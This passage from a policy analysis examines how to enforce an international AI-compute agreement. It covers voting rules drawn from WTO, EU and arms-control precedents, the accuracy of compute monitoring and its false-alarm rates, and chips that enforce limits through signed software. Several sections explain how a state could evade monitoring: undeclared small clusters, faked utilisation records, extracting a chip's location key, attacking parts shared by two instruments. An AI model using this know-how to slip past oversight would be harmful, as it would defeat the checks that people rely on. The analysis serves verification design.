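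The United States had pushed for this system. Elsig and Eckhardt (2015) report that American negotiators were unhappy because others, particularly the Europeans, could often block panels. The negotiators also expected few cases against the United States, which went on to become the WTO's most frequent defendant.

The reverse vote made retaliation nearly certain, but retaliation remained slow and limited. After the members set up a panel, the rules allow up to 12 months for a ruling and an appeal, normally no more than 15 months for the loser to comply, and about two months for arbitrators to set the size of the retaliation. Together these steps can take about 29 months, which is longer than the pause in Gan's main example would last even if the response were instant. Large cases take much longer. The United States complained about European subsidies to Airbus in 2004 and won permission to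 retaliate in 2019.

The retaliation must also be equivalent to the harm the winner suffers, and it does not make up for past losses. Downs and colleagues' model shows why this deters poorly when a cheater gains more than its victim loses. Under such rules, a state that trained a forbidden AI model could use it for more than two years, then delete it and owe nothing.

### Appeals to an empty court

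Under WTO rules, rulings and retaliation went ahead unless all members agreed to block them, but appointing appeal judges still required consensus. The judges served four-year terms, and three of them had to hear each case. The United States began refusing to agree to replacements. According to METI's *Developments around the WTO Appellate Body*, a Japanese government account, terms ran out one after another from June 2017 until only one judge remained in December 2019. That judge's term ended a year later.

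A panel's report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can stop a ruling by appealing to a body that has no judges. Pahis (2024), in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*, calls this appealing "into the void". Panels issued 25 reports from 2020 to 2022, and governments appealed 18 of them into the void. Defendants filed 17 of these appeals, blocking 68% of all the reports, compared with 21% under GATT.

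Twenty-five reports is a small sample, but the veto seems to have come back stronger than before. An appeal may also be less embarrassing than the old veto because it is an ordinary legal step, whereas a government that blocked a GATT report had to do so openly in front of the other members. The United States filed eight of the 18 appeals. In February 2026, it appealed a ruling on its own tax credits to the Appellate Body, which it was keeping empty (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

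On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies. It was the 102nd attempt, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), and the United States refused again. About four fifths of the members support the proposal, enough to satisfy almost any supermajority rule, but these appointments require consensus.

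The United States objects that the judges created obligations that members had never accepted, and it cites 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The complaints had some merit. In April 2020, 19 members announced a substitute in which arbitrators hear appeals between governments that have joined. The members asked the arbitrators to finish within 90 days and told them to decide only what each case required. Pahis describes these rules as responsive to American criticism.

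The substitute appeal system had 26 members by the end of 2023, including the EU and China but not the United States. It works only if both sides belong or agree to arbitrate. In the five disputes where both sides had done so, the loser appealed only twice. In the 22 disputes where governments could instead appeal to a court that was unable to hear the case, at least one did so in 18. Many of those appeals were therefore probably attempts to avoid a penalty, and the governments might have accepted the rulings if a working court could have heard their appeals.

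The collapse also seems to have discouraged complaints for a while. Governments filed about seven a year from 2020 to 2022, down from an earlier average of 24, though *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) records a partial recovery. The penalty still works when the loser accepts the ruling. Around the end of 2025, members authorised the EU to retaliate against the United States in a dispute over olives, according to SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*.

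Drafters of an AI agreement could prevent a similar collapse by adding a sentence or two to the text. It could keep judges in office until the members elect successors, or make a first ruling final if nobody is available to hear an appeal. In October 2026, seven years after the appeals stopped, WTO members held a session on making panel reports final, but adopting that change also requires consensus.

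### Two states that could protect each other

The EU has two ways to punish a member that undermines its courts or other basic values. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union allows the other members to suspend a state's voting rights, but only after their leaders have unanimously found a serious and persistent breach. The accused state cannot vote and abstentions do not prevent a finding, but a single ally can block it by voting no.

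The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened this procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament opened it against Hungary in September 2018. Each government said it would shield the other. An earlier step, a finding of a clear risk of a breach, needs only four fifths of the other states, or 21 of 26, so two allies could not have blocked it. But ministers had held hearings on both countries and voted on neither by May 2024, when the Commission closed the Polish case after a change of government in Warsaw. They probably saw little point in a warning when the penalty could not follow.

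In 2020, the EU created another penalty with a different voting rule. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2092* (2020) lets the Commission propose withholding EU money when breaches of the rule of law threaten the budget. National ministers in the Council of the EU decide by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 states with 65% of the population. Poland and Hungary together have about a tenth of the population, so they could no longer block a penalty on their own. The Commission's 2018 draft went further by using a reverse vote, but the governments removed it during the negotiations.

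Poland and Hungary did not have enough votes to defeat the regulation, so in November 2020 they blocked the EU's seven-year budget, which needs unanimity. To get the budget through, the other leaders accepted that the Commission would propose no penalties until the EU's Court of Justice had ruled on the regulation. The European Commission (2026) describes how it screened sources for possible breaches in the meantime. The court upheld the regulation in February 2022, and the Commission opened its case against Hungary that April.

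The ministers adopted *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2506* on 15 December 2022, nearly two years after the regulation took effect. It suspended about €6.3 billion until Hungary took steps to prevent the misuse of EU funds, according to eucrim's *Council Adopted Historic Decision on Budget Protection vis-à-vis Hungary*. The Commission had asked for €7.5 billion. Ministers justified the lower figure by citing reforms Hungary had begun, but Hungary was also holding up an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and a minimum corporate tax, both of which needed unanimous approval. It dropped both objections as part of the same settlement.

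The Hungarian case is the closest comparison because largely the same governments judged the same state under two rules within a few years. But the two cases differed in other ways. Losing money is less drastic than losing voting rights. In the funding case, the Commission had to show a risk to the budget, which is a narrower question than whether a state respects European values. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also divided Poland from Hungary, making Poland a less dependable ally.

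The regulation also lets an accused state that thinks the procedure unfair ask for a discussion among the EU's heads of government, which may delay the decision by about three months. Civic Space Watch (2022) warned that governments could use this right routinely. A three-month delay would matter little in a dispute about public procurement, but a hidden training run could be finished by then.

Ending the penalty takes another Commission proposal and another qualified majority, so no single accuser can keep it in place, whereas a single permanent member of the Security Council can keep the sanctions on Iran in place. Hungary reported new reforms on 9 September 2026, five months after an election brought in a new government. The Commission proposed restoring the money two weeks later (The Brussels Times, *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress*, 2026).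 Euronews reported on 13 October that the restrictions were over (*EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026).

About €2 billion of the original sum had expired by then, because the EU cannot restore suspended money more than two years after the year it was budgeted for. These losses gave Hungary a growing reason to settle. But the suspension lasted almost four years and ended only after voters had replaced the government, so it is weak evidence that the penalty changed that government's behaviour.

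### A fine of zero euros

For budget discipline, EU governments did accept a reverse vote. States that use the euro are supposed to keep their annual deficits below 3% of national income. In November 2003, the Commission wanted to move France and Germany a step closer to fines for exceeding that limit. Neither could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's, and the Commission's proposals failed to win a majority. In 2011, after the euro debt crisis, governments changed the rule so that a fine the Commission recommends takes effect unless a qualified majority of the other euro states rejects it within ten days.

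The new rule was soon tested. Spain's deficit in 2015 was 5.1% of national income, and in July 2016 ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. The standard fine was 0.2% of national income, or more than €2 billion for Spain. The Commission had the power to reduce the fine and recommended zero for both countries, and ministers let the recommendation stand.

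The Commission had arguments for leniency. Both countries had been through deep recessions, and British voters had just decided to leave the EU. But politics had affected its judgement before. When an interviewer asked in May 2016 why France had received so much leeway, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, replied "because it is France". A reverse vote favours whatever the proposer puts forward. Spain would have needed a large majority to block a proposed fine of €2 billion, but because the Commission proposed zero, any government that wanted a fine would have needed that majority instead.

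The EU has fined governments for false reporting. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 because the Valencia region had misreported its finances, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 for similar conduct in Salzburg. These fines needed an ordinary vote in favour, which should have made them harder to impose than a deficit fine. But the sums were small, and investigators had established a specific falsehood, so ministers did not have to judge a whole economic policy. In an AI agreement, a false declaration of chips may likewise be easier to punish than a disputed training run.

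In 2024, the EU cut the standard deficit fine to 0.05% of national income every six months, partly because it hoped governments would find a smaller fine easier to impose. Downs recommends the opposite, a larger penalty that requires better evidence. His reasoning works if governments impose the penalty once the evidence is good enough. In 2016, nobody disputed the country's figures, but the EU still did not fine Spain.

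### Votes to inspect

Two arms control texts require a vote on whether inspectors may enter a suspicious site. One is the Iran nuclear deal. If Iran refused access, it had 14 days to reach an agreement with the inspectors. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide by five votes out of eight, and Iran then had three days to comply. Iran, Russia and China had only three votes between them, so they could not block access if the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the EU voted together.

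The negotiators knew that Iran would be the accused and that Russia and China were its friends, so they set the threshold at five votes, which the five Western members could reach on their own only if they all agreed. When the United States gave up its seat in 2018, the text still required five votes, so the four remaining Western members needed Iran, Russia or China to vote with them. There is no public record that the Commission ever voted on access, so nobody knows whether the original majority would have held together. An AI agreement that required a fixed number of votes would be similarly vulnerable if one key member left.

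The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires a vote by a larger group. Any party can ask for an inspection of a suspected nuclear test, but it goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council approve it within 96 hours. The treaty divides the seats among regions, with ten for North America and Western Europe, so a Western request would need at least 20 votes from elsewhere. Twenty-two members can stop an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away.

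Only four years before the test ban treaty, many of the same governments had agreed on a reverse vote for challenge inspections of chemical weapons, meaning an inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. During the test ban negotiations, China pressed for inspections to require a two-thirds vote in favour, and the requirement of 30 votes was a compromise. Neither rule has been used, and the test ban treaty is not in force because the United States, China and several other states whose ratification it needs have not ratified it.

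### When a supermajority works

| Decision | Rule | Who can block it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATT ruling, until 1994 | Consensus to adopt | The loser alone | 28 of 136 reports blocked by the accused |
| WTO ruling, since 1995 | Consensus to reject | All members together, including the winner | Never blocked by a vote, but often by appeals since 2019 |
| Loss of EU voting rights | Unanimity without the accused | One ally | No vote on Poland or Hungary by May 2024 |
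| Loss of EU funds | Qualified majority in favour | 13 states, or four with over 35% of the population | €6.3 billion suspended |
| EU deficit fine, since 2011 | Qualified majority to reject | Most other euro states, or the Commission alone | Fine of zero in 2016 |
| Access to sites in Iran | Five of eight in favour | Four members | No recorded vote |
| Test ban inspection | 30 of 51 in favour | 22 members | Not in force |

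A supermajority rule can work if the likely accused has too few allies to block a vote. This is easier in an agreement aimed at one state, such as the Iran deal, than in an AI agreement, where the same threshold would have to work against both the United States and China. Neither government can be sure how many allies it will have in ten years, and each has a reason to ask for a threshold that would let it block penalties today. When the accused is close to having enough allies to block a vote, as in the ten-party model, one more ally can rule out any penalty.

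How abstentions are counted may matter as much as the threshold. The 2021 decision to suspend Syria's voting rights in the OPCW passed with 85% of the votes cast, but 34 members abstained. If abstentions had counted as votes cast, the share would have been 64%, just short of the required two thirds. Many states would want to stay out of a dispute between the United States and China, so an AI agreement that counted abstentions as votes against would rarely penalise either. If abstentions did not count, a handful of states could impose a grave penalty while the rest abstained. Requiring a minimum number of votes in favour would limit that risk.

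Barring the accused from voting is an easy improvement, especially in a small group, but it did not stop Poland and Hungary, or France and Germany in 2003, from protecting each other. Drafters could also bar any party facing a charge from voting on the others. An accuser could then remove an opponent's allies from the vote by accusing them too, so this second bar should apply only after inspectors have found some evidence against them.

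More than one party should be able to propose a penalty. The Commission's sole right to propose fines meant a fine could also be blocked before anyone voted, and it made the reverse vote useless in 2016. Under WTO rules, the government that suffered the harm can ask for retaliation, and nobody else can shelve the request. Letting more parties propose penalties would lead to more unfounded charges, but a supermajority vote is good at stopping those if the parties judge the evidence independently.

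The hardest problem is the leverage that countries have outside the vote. Hungary used its veto over the budget, and later over aid to Ukraine, to delay or soften a penalty that it could not vote down. The United States similarly used its veto over the appointment of judges. Drafters of an AI agreement can remove such vetoes from the agreement by protecting appointments, funding and inspectors' mandates, but they have much less control over the countries' other dealings with each other. The accused country could be a voter's main supplier of chips, cloud computing or critical minerals, or its military protector, and the voter would know before voting what it stood to lose.

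## Whether compute monitoring is accurate enough to start a penalty by itself

With an automatic trigger, the accused state can't pressure anyone to vote against a penalty, so the trigger's fairness depends on how often the measurement is wrong and in which direction.

### What the instruments would measure

For AI, the instruments would track how many chips a state has declared, where they are, whether they are training new models or running existing ones, and how many FLOP a training run has used.

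The first two are mostly a matter of counting. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state would register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days, listing the chips' type, location and serial numbers, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors could then compare the register with the chips in the racks, but a mismatch can still be innocent. The draft treats a broken chip as a working one until somebody certifies its destruction, so a technician who throws away a failed card without that certification creates a discrepancy.

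Servers around the world could also check a chip's location remotely by timing how long it takes to answer, which limits how far it can be from each server. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the weak spot is the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself. Anyone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

The other two quantities are harder to measure, because inspectors have to infer calculations from power use, heat, network traffic or the operator's own records. The draft's central ban, on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, depends on the quantity that is hardest to measure.

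### Sixteen chips for a week

An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 16 of them perform up to about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, they would take about 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the draft's monitoring begins, and about two years to reach the banned size of 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft lets clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents go undeclared because a banned training run on one would take too long to be practical, though their owners could easily do smaller runs.

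The calculation depends on the number format, because an H100 runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the draft counts the 8-bit operations in full. Scher and colleagues get the same 7.3 days by assuming 8-bit training at half of peak speed. A meter that recorded only how long the chips were busy could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

The draft also bans post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP, a limit that fits less well with the 16-chip rule. Sixteen chips at full speed reach that limit in 73 days, so a group could break the ban on a cluster it never had to declare, and instruments at declared sites would not detect it.

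Larger hidden sites are a bigger problem. The table shows how long a site of each size would need at full 16-bit speed and how Koopmanschap and Barten describe its appearance from outside. Real runs might take twice as long.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | No duty to declare |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units |
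| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Mostly detectable unless someone hides it |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | Hard to hide |

An undeclared site with 1,000 chips could break the ban in under two weeks, and from above it would look like many ordinary buildings. An automatic trigger relies only on instruments that inspectors have installed, so it would never detect a violation there. It would mostly apply to the states and companies that had declared their chips.

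Koopmanschap and Barten also looked for hidden chips by comparing production with known ownership. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A site with one per cent of those could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day.

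Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge the limits of their evidence. Their estimate that satellites can find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on one analysis, in which a classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten also judge only technical feasibility. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. If a government obstructed inspectors, monitoring would work less well than they estimate.

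### Which signals are ready

The studies broadly agree that people can start work now and that most of the instruments need years of development.

| Signal | Readiness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | Usable now, given access | Undeclared sites |
| Chips that report their location | Needs more secure chips | A stolen key |
| Power and heat sensors | Needs development | How efficiently the chips are working |
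| Taps on network traffic | Needs development | Forbidden work disguised as a declared job |
| Re-running a sample of declared work | Needs development | Records faked to pass the test |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable now | Violations known only to a few loyal staff |

Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that states can spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. They expect sensors and taps outside the chips to come first, perhaps after several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take years, because manufacturers would have to design them, build them and replace much of the existing stock.

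*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is similarly hopeful about verification overall, but it describes the "vast majority" of the methods it covers as not ready. It predicts that inspectors would struggle to classify a chip's work from power readings if a well-resourced state were trying to mislead them.

The most detailed study, by Baker and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, is a working paper based on published research and 18 expert interviews. It describes six layers of verification, each of which could eventually check compliance on its own. The team expects that a determined state could get around the chip features, sensors and taps until research advances substantially. Chip security features have a mixed record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of two such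 technologies.

Baker and colleagues' optimism applies to thousands of AI chips working for several months, a scale well above the limit in the draft's ban. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months at half speed would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the banned amount. They warn that smaller violations can fall within the margin of error of approximate methods such as power sensors. An agreement with a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP could rely on those methods much sooner than one with a limit of 10²⁴.

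The monitoring methods that are ready now produce testimony, headcounts and chip counts. These can support an accusation or an inspector's finding, but none of them measures how many FLOP a training run used, which an automatic penalty for breaking the main ban would need.

### From power readings to FLOP

In principle, inspectors could calculate a site's computation by multiplying its power use at each moment by the number of operations its chips perform per unit of energy, and adding up the results. The number of operations per unit of energy is hard to determine because it changes with the number format, the clock speed, the cooling and the amount of data moving in and out of memory. While training its Llama 3 model, Meta noticed that its chips' output varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

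Baker and colleagues describe another method, which checks whether the declared work accounts for the time that the chips were busy:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

Utilisation is a chip's speed on useful work as a share of its peak speed. It can range from below 1% to about 90%, and training runs commonly reach around 50%.

An honest laboratory that runs 10,000 H100s for a 30-day month uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors assume 50% utilisation but the laboratory achieves only 35%, its declared work will account for 70% of those chip-hours. The other 2.16 million would be enough for a hidden run of about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly four times the ban's threshold, so a tripwire would fire.

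If the inspectors instead assume 35%, the honest laboratory passes, but a cheating laboratory whose engineers reach 50% can finish the declared work in 70% of the time and use the rest for a forbidden run. The records look identical in the two cases, so the inspectors' assumption determines whether they risk penalizing an honest laboratory or missing a violation.

Better estimates would narrow the gap. Baker's team suggests modelling each workload in more detail, or sending engineers to help honest operators reach the assumed efficiency. But the estimates would have to be very precise. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1% of a month's computing at half speed is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An error no larger than Meta's daily variation could hide a forbidden run every month.

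Physical restrictions could make some of this measurement unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could run existing text models efficiently but couldn't usefully join others in a large training run. Inspectors would only have to check the cables. But a single group running at full speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months, so enforcing the draft's low limit would require smaller groups or extra checks.

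### Six false alarms a year

Even an accurate instrument produces mostly false alarms if violations are rare. If 500 sites report monthly and 0.1% of reports from honest sites set off an alarm, the 6,000 reports a year would produce about six false alarms. The 0.1% rate is an assumption, since most of these instruments exist only as proposals.

If a real violation happens once every five years and the instrument catches 90% of them, it raises 0.18 true alarms a year. The share of alarms that are real is then

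0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 6) ≈ 3%.

If these alarms triggered penalties automatically, an innocent party would be penalized about every two months. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 33,000 reports for even half of the alarms to be real.

Monthly reports are slow for a site that can break the ban in 28 hours, but more frequent reports would produce more false alarms. If the sites reported daily and the false-alarm rate per report stayed the same, there would be about 180 false alarms a year, and one alarm in a thousand would be real.

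A state with many sites would also have little reason to comply. Suppose it hosts 200 of the 500 sites. In any year, it has a 91% chance of at least one false alarm if it is honest and a 99% chance of some alarm if it cheats. The loss from the penalty would have to be about 12 times the gain from cheating to deter it, by the formula used earlier for voting rules.

Requiring two independent instruments to agree would nearly eliminate false alarms. Both would wrongly flag the same report only once in a million reports, or 0.006 times a year. Together they would confirm 81% of real violations, which gives 0.162 true alarms a year, so about 96% of alarms would be real. For the state with 200 sites, the penalty would need to be only about 1.2 times the gain. However, nearly one violation in five would escape detection, up from one in ten.

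That improvement depends almost entirely on the two instruments' false alarms being independent. If one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both instruments, the share of joint alarms that are real falls from 96% to 71%. If one in ten does, the share falls to 21%, and an innocent party suffers a penalty about every 20 months.

Two instruments could be wrong for the same reason. Power sensors and network taps might both rely on the same estimate of a new chip's efficiency. A better training method could change power use and data traffic at once, making every site that adopted it look suspicious in the same week. The instruments might also contain parts from one supplier, or send their readings to the same computers for analysis. A cheat would look for these shared parts, because one attack on them would defeat both instruments.

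Baker and colleagues call their six layers "largely independent", and some pairs do seem to have little in common. For example, a drifting sensor wouldn't make an employee's testimony wrong. Harack and colleagues suggest running two technical schemes in parallel, one using security features in the chips and the other using network equipment, so that trust in one doesn't depend on trust in the other. But because the failures in question are rare, engineers could confirm that two systems fail independently only by running both for years and comparing their mistakes.

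### The 150-kiloton limit

American officials once made public accusations based on a measurement with this kind of hidden error. In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for numerical caps, which they say prevent disputes over what vaguer wording means. The two governments agreed on what 150 kilotons meant, but they spent much of the 1980s arguing about whether Soviet tests had exceeded it.

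In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". American scientists had no instruments at the Soviet test site, so they estimated each explosion's size, or yield, from distant seismic recordings. The conversion has the form

m = a + b × log₁₀ Y,

where m is the magnitude of the seismic waves and Y is the yield in kilotons. Analysts work out the constants a and b from explosions whose yield they already know, and the Americans knew the yields of their own tests in Nevada. For hard rock there, a is about 3.92 and b about 0.81.

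Nevada lies above hot rock that absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits them better, so the same explosion produces a larger magnitude. Later estimates for the Kazakh site are about 4.45 for a and 0.75 for b. A magnitude of 6.0 therefore means about 370 kilotons with the Nevada constants and about 117 kilotons with the Kazakh ones. A correction of only about 0.4 units of magnitude reduces the estimated yield to about a third. If an automatic penalty had relied on the Nevada constants, a lawful Soviet test of about 45 kilotons could have triggered it.

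The American government corrected for part of the difference, but many seismologists thought the correction was too small. In 1984 Lynn Sykes and Inés Cifuentes checked the estimates with surface waves, which this absorption affects much less. They found that the seven largest Soviet tests under the treaty had nearly identical yields, all close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect from a state testing up to a limit and respecting it. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that Soviet testing was consistent with compliance.

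The two governments settled the matter by measuring each other's explosions. In August and September 1988, each let the other's scientists bring instruments to a test at its own site. One method used a cable in a nearby hole. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists estimated the yield from the speed of the crushing. A new protocol in 1990 allowed on-site measurements of larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

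The negotiators had partly foreseen the problem and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but would be grounds for consultation. The two sides had also promised to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests for calibration, but only after ratifying the treaty. American doubts about verification helped to delay ratification, which delayed the exchange of data that could have reduced those doubts.

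Compute monitoring is open to the same kind of calibration error as the Nevada constants. Inspectors who calibrate their sensors on NVIDIA chips in American data centres may misjudge Huawei chips in Chinese ones, and the error would look like a pattern of cheating by one country. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring each state to run test jobs of known size on its own hardware, with foreign inspectors present, before any alarm can trigger a penalty. The parties would need to repeat these tests for each new generation of chips.

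### What a crossed line cannot settle

A reliable instrument could establish that a site passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Whether this was a violation may depend on facts that no meter records.

Compute monitoring cannot determine by itself what counts as a single run. The draft's definition covers fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches over training settings, as long as they change the model. An engineer who restarts a failed run from a saved copy, or trains ten versions and keeps the best, has used far more computing than the final model needed. The instruments can add up the total, but somebody has to decide which parts belong to the same run. Whether a run breaks the limits also depends on the model's history. With approval, a company could spend 5 × 10²³ FLOP on training a new model, but spending the same amount on a model that predates the agreement would break the post-training limit.

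The purpose of a run can also make it lawful. The draft allows exceptions above 10²⁴ FLOP for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the agreement's technical body considers safe. A tripwire would need a list of current exceptions, and a missing or late entry would cause a false penalty.

The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove the developers' intent. This presumption is workable for deciding whether to stop a training run, but it is harsh as the basis for a national penalty because it treats a company's accounting mistake like a secret government programme.

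Compute monitoring also doesn't establish who is responsible for a violation. A company in one state may rent chips in a second state from a provider based in a third. The meter can identify the chips, but the agreement has to specify who should be penalised. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at who reported the violation. A cloud provider or host government should usually notice one before international inspectors do, so its silence would suggest complicity. That inference is reasonable, but it takes time and judgement, which an automatic trigger doesn't allow for.

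### Who moves the line

If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, then in a little over four years a developer could match today's 10²⁴-FLOP model with 10²² FLOP, an amount the draft would leave unmonitored. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, or roughly two years of progress.

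Somebody will have to keep lowering the threshold, and each change can turn a lawful run into a violation. Suppose a company is halfway through an approved run of 8 × 10²³ FLOP when officials lower the threshold to 5 × 10²³. If crossing the threshold automatically triggered the penalty, it would start a few days later, even though the company had changed nothing. A new limit should apply only to runs that start after it takes effect, and inspectors should deal separately with any earlier run that now looks dangerous.

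If every change needs the agreement of both the United States and China, either could keep an outdated limit in place by refusing to lower it. The draft tries to get around this with temporary emergency changes that lapse after 30 days unless the parties' council approves them. The agreement could instead lower the limit automatically every year unless the parties vote to stop it. But if restrictions on research succeeded in slowing progress, the limit could fall too far, and harmless work would then set off the tripwire. Changing the limit is harder with chips that shut themselves down at a cap, since it may mean updating the software on every chip.

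### Alarms that start an inspection

The arithmetic looks very different when an alarm sends inspectors instead of starting a penalty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic challenge inspections, described earlier, but not automatic penalties. Their monitoring network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that companies volunteer. On-site inspections would be the second layer, triggered by an anomaly, a state's request or a routine schedule.

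The proposal came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and leaves the calibration of the triggers to later work. That is a large omission, since a badly calibrated trigger would produce either constant inspections or none. But a false alarm leads only to a visit. Six unnecessary inspections a year, or even the 180 that daily reporting would bring, are few compared with the IAEA's 3,000 or so verification activities. Finding skilled inspectors may be harder than paying for the visits. Andersson Sundén's team puts inspectors' salaries at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000, against $500,000 or more for senior engineers working on advanced AI.

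An inspection also improves the evidence. Suppose inspectors confirm 80% of real violations and wrongly confirm 1% of false alarms. In the example with one instrument and monthly reports, they would confirm 0.144 real violations and 0.06 false ones a year. About 71% of confirmed cases would then be real, compared with 3% of alarms. That may still be too low for a severe penalty, and the calculation assumes the inspectors' mistakes have different causes from the instrument's.

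Inspectors may still arrive too late, but the parties can give them more time by setting the alarm well below the banned level. An instrument at a site of 10,000 H100s could raise an alarm at 10²³ FLOP, after about three hours and a day before the run reached the banned level. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours, so they could arrive in time if they were already in the country and the host let them in. Otherwise, the parties could order a temporary shutdown of the cluster while the inspectors travel, which Baker and colleagues list as an emergency measure. A shutdown would be costly for an honest company, but the parties can end it and compensate the owner.

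Some events are still clear enough for an automatic penalty. A state might refuse access, as discussed with the IAEA, fail to file its register after a warning, or keep more than 16 H100-equivalents at an undeclared site. Inspectors can report these facts without estimating FLOP, so a false reading is much less likely. A state trying to hide a forbidden run would probably have to do one of these things once an alarm had led to an inspection.

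A broken camera or seal should not trigger a penalty by itself, because equipment can fail without tampering. The IAEA relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If 1% of them failed this way each year, there would be more than 240 failures. An agreement that treated each one as a violation would soon punish states for faulty equipment, so the first response should be to send a repair crew and an inspector.

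## Chips that enforce the penalty and who holds their keys

Even with a perfect alarm, someone still has to carry out the penalty, and the restored UN sanctions on Iran show that states can decline to do so. If the penalty is a loss of computing power, the chips themselves could impose it. The chips that the accused state already owns would stop working, so no exporter would have to cancel a shipment.

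*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that could enforce the penalty. Manufacturers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor, so it could count the FLOP in a training run and block the run at a limit. It could also certify, for example, that a model took less than a certain number of FLOP to train, without revealing anything else about the model. If somebody tried to break in, the device would erase its secret keys and perhaps permanently disable the AI chip.

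The processor's software contains the rules, and the processor accepts new software only if the required parties have signed it. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The key holders could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states, so when drafters choose them, they also choose who can trigger the penalties.

These chips are still a proposal. Scher and colleagues estimate that a version able to resist a capable state that fears getting caught would take two to five years to develop. Retrofitting existing chips might then take another year or two.

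### How a missing signature becomes a penalty

A limit built into the chip works before there is anything to punish. If the processor blocks a run at 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody has to accuse the state that attempted it. But the limit has to be a program that recognises a forbidden computation from technical facts alone, and the harm a computation does often depends on how people use its result.

Expiry dates give the key holders a more general power. Petrie and colleagues suggest that each processor would need new software regularly, perhaps every three months, and would otherwise stop the AI chip from running. This resembles the reverse vote on Iran, because the chips stop unless enough parties act to keep them going. Here, though, nobody has to allege a violation, and at each deadline a party can refuse to sign for any reason.

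If every chip runs the same software, a state that refuses to sign stops its own chips too. To punish one state, the parties would need licences for individual devices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a device running, so disabling it would take a refusal by all of them. That would protect small states from a hostile great power, but a great power that is one of the licensing states could always license its own chips.

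### Who can abuse or paralyse each signing rule

In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a few major states or blocs act as "approvers", who must all sign any new rule. They also consider several variations.

| Signing rule | Who can abuse it | Who can paralyse it |
|---|---|---|
| All approvers must sign | A state that has secretly escaped the current rules | Any one approver |
| k of n votes are enough | Any bloc with k votes | Any bloc with more than n − k votes |
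| Software expires unless renewed | Anyone whose signature the renewal needs | The same parties |
| Some fraction can extend old software | An approver that secretly extends it for its own chips | A bloc large enough to refuse the extension |
| Some computing always stays available | A violator that works within the allowance | Nobody, for the protected uses |

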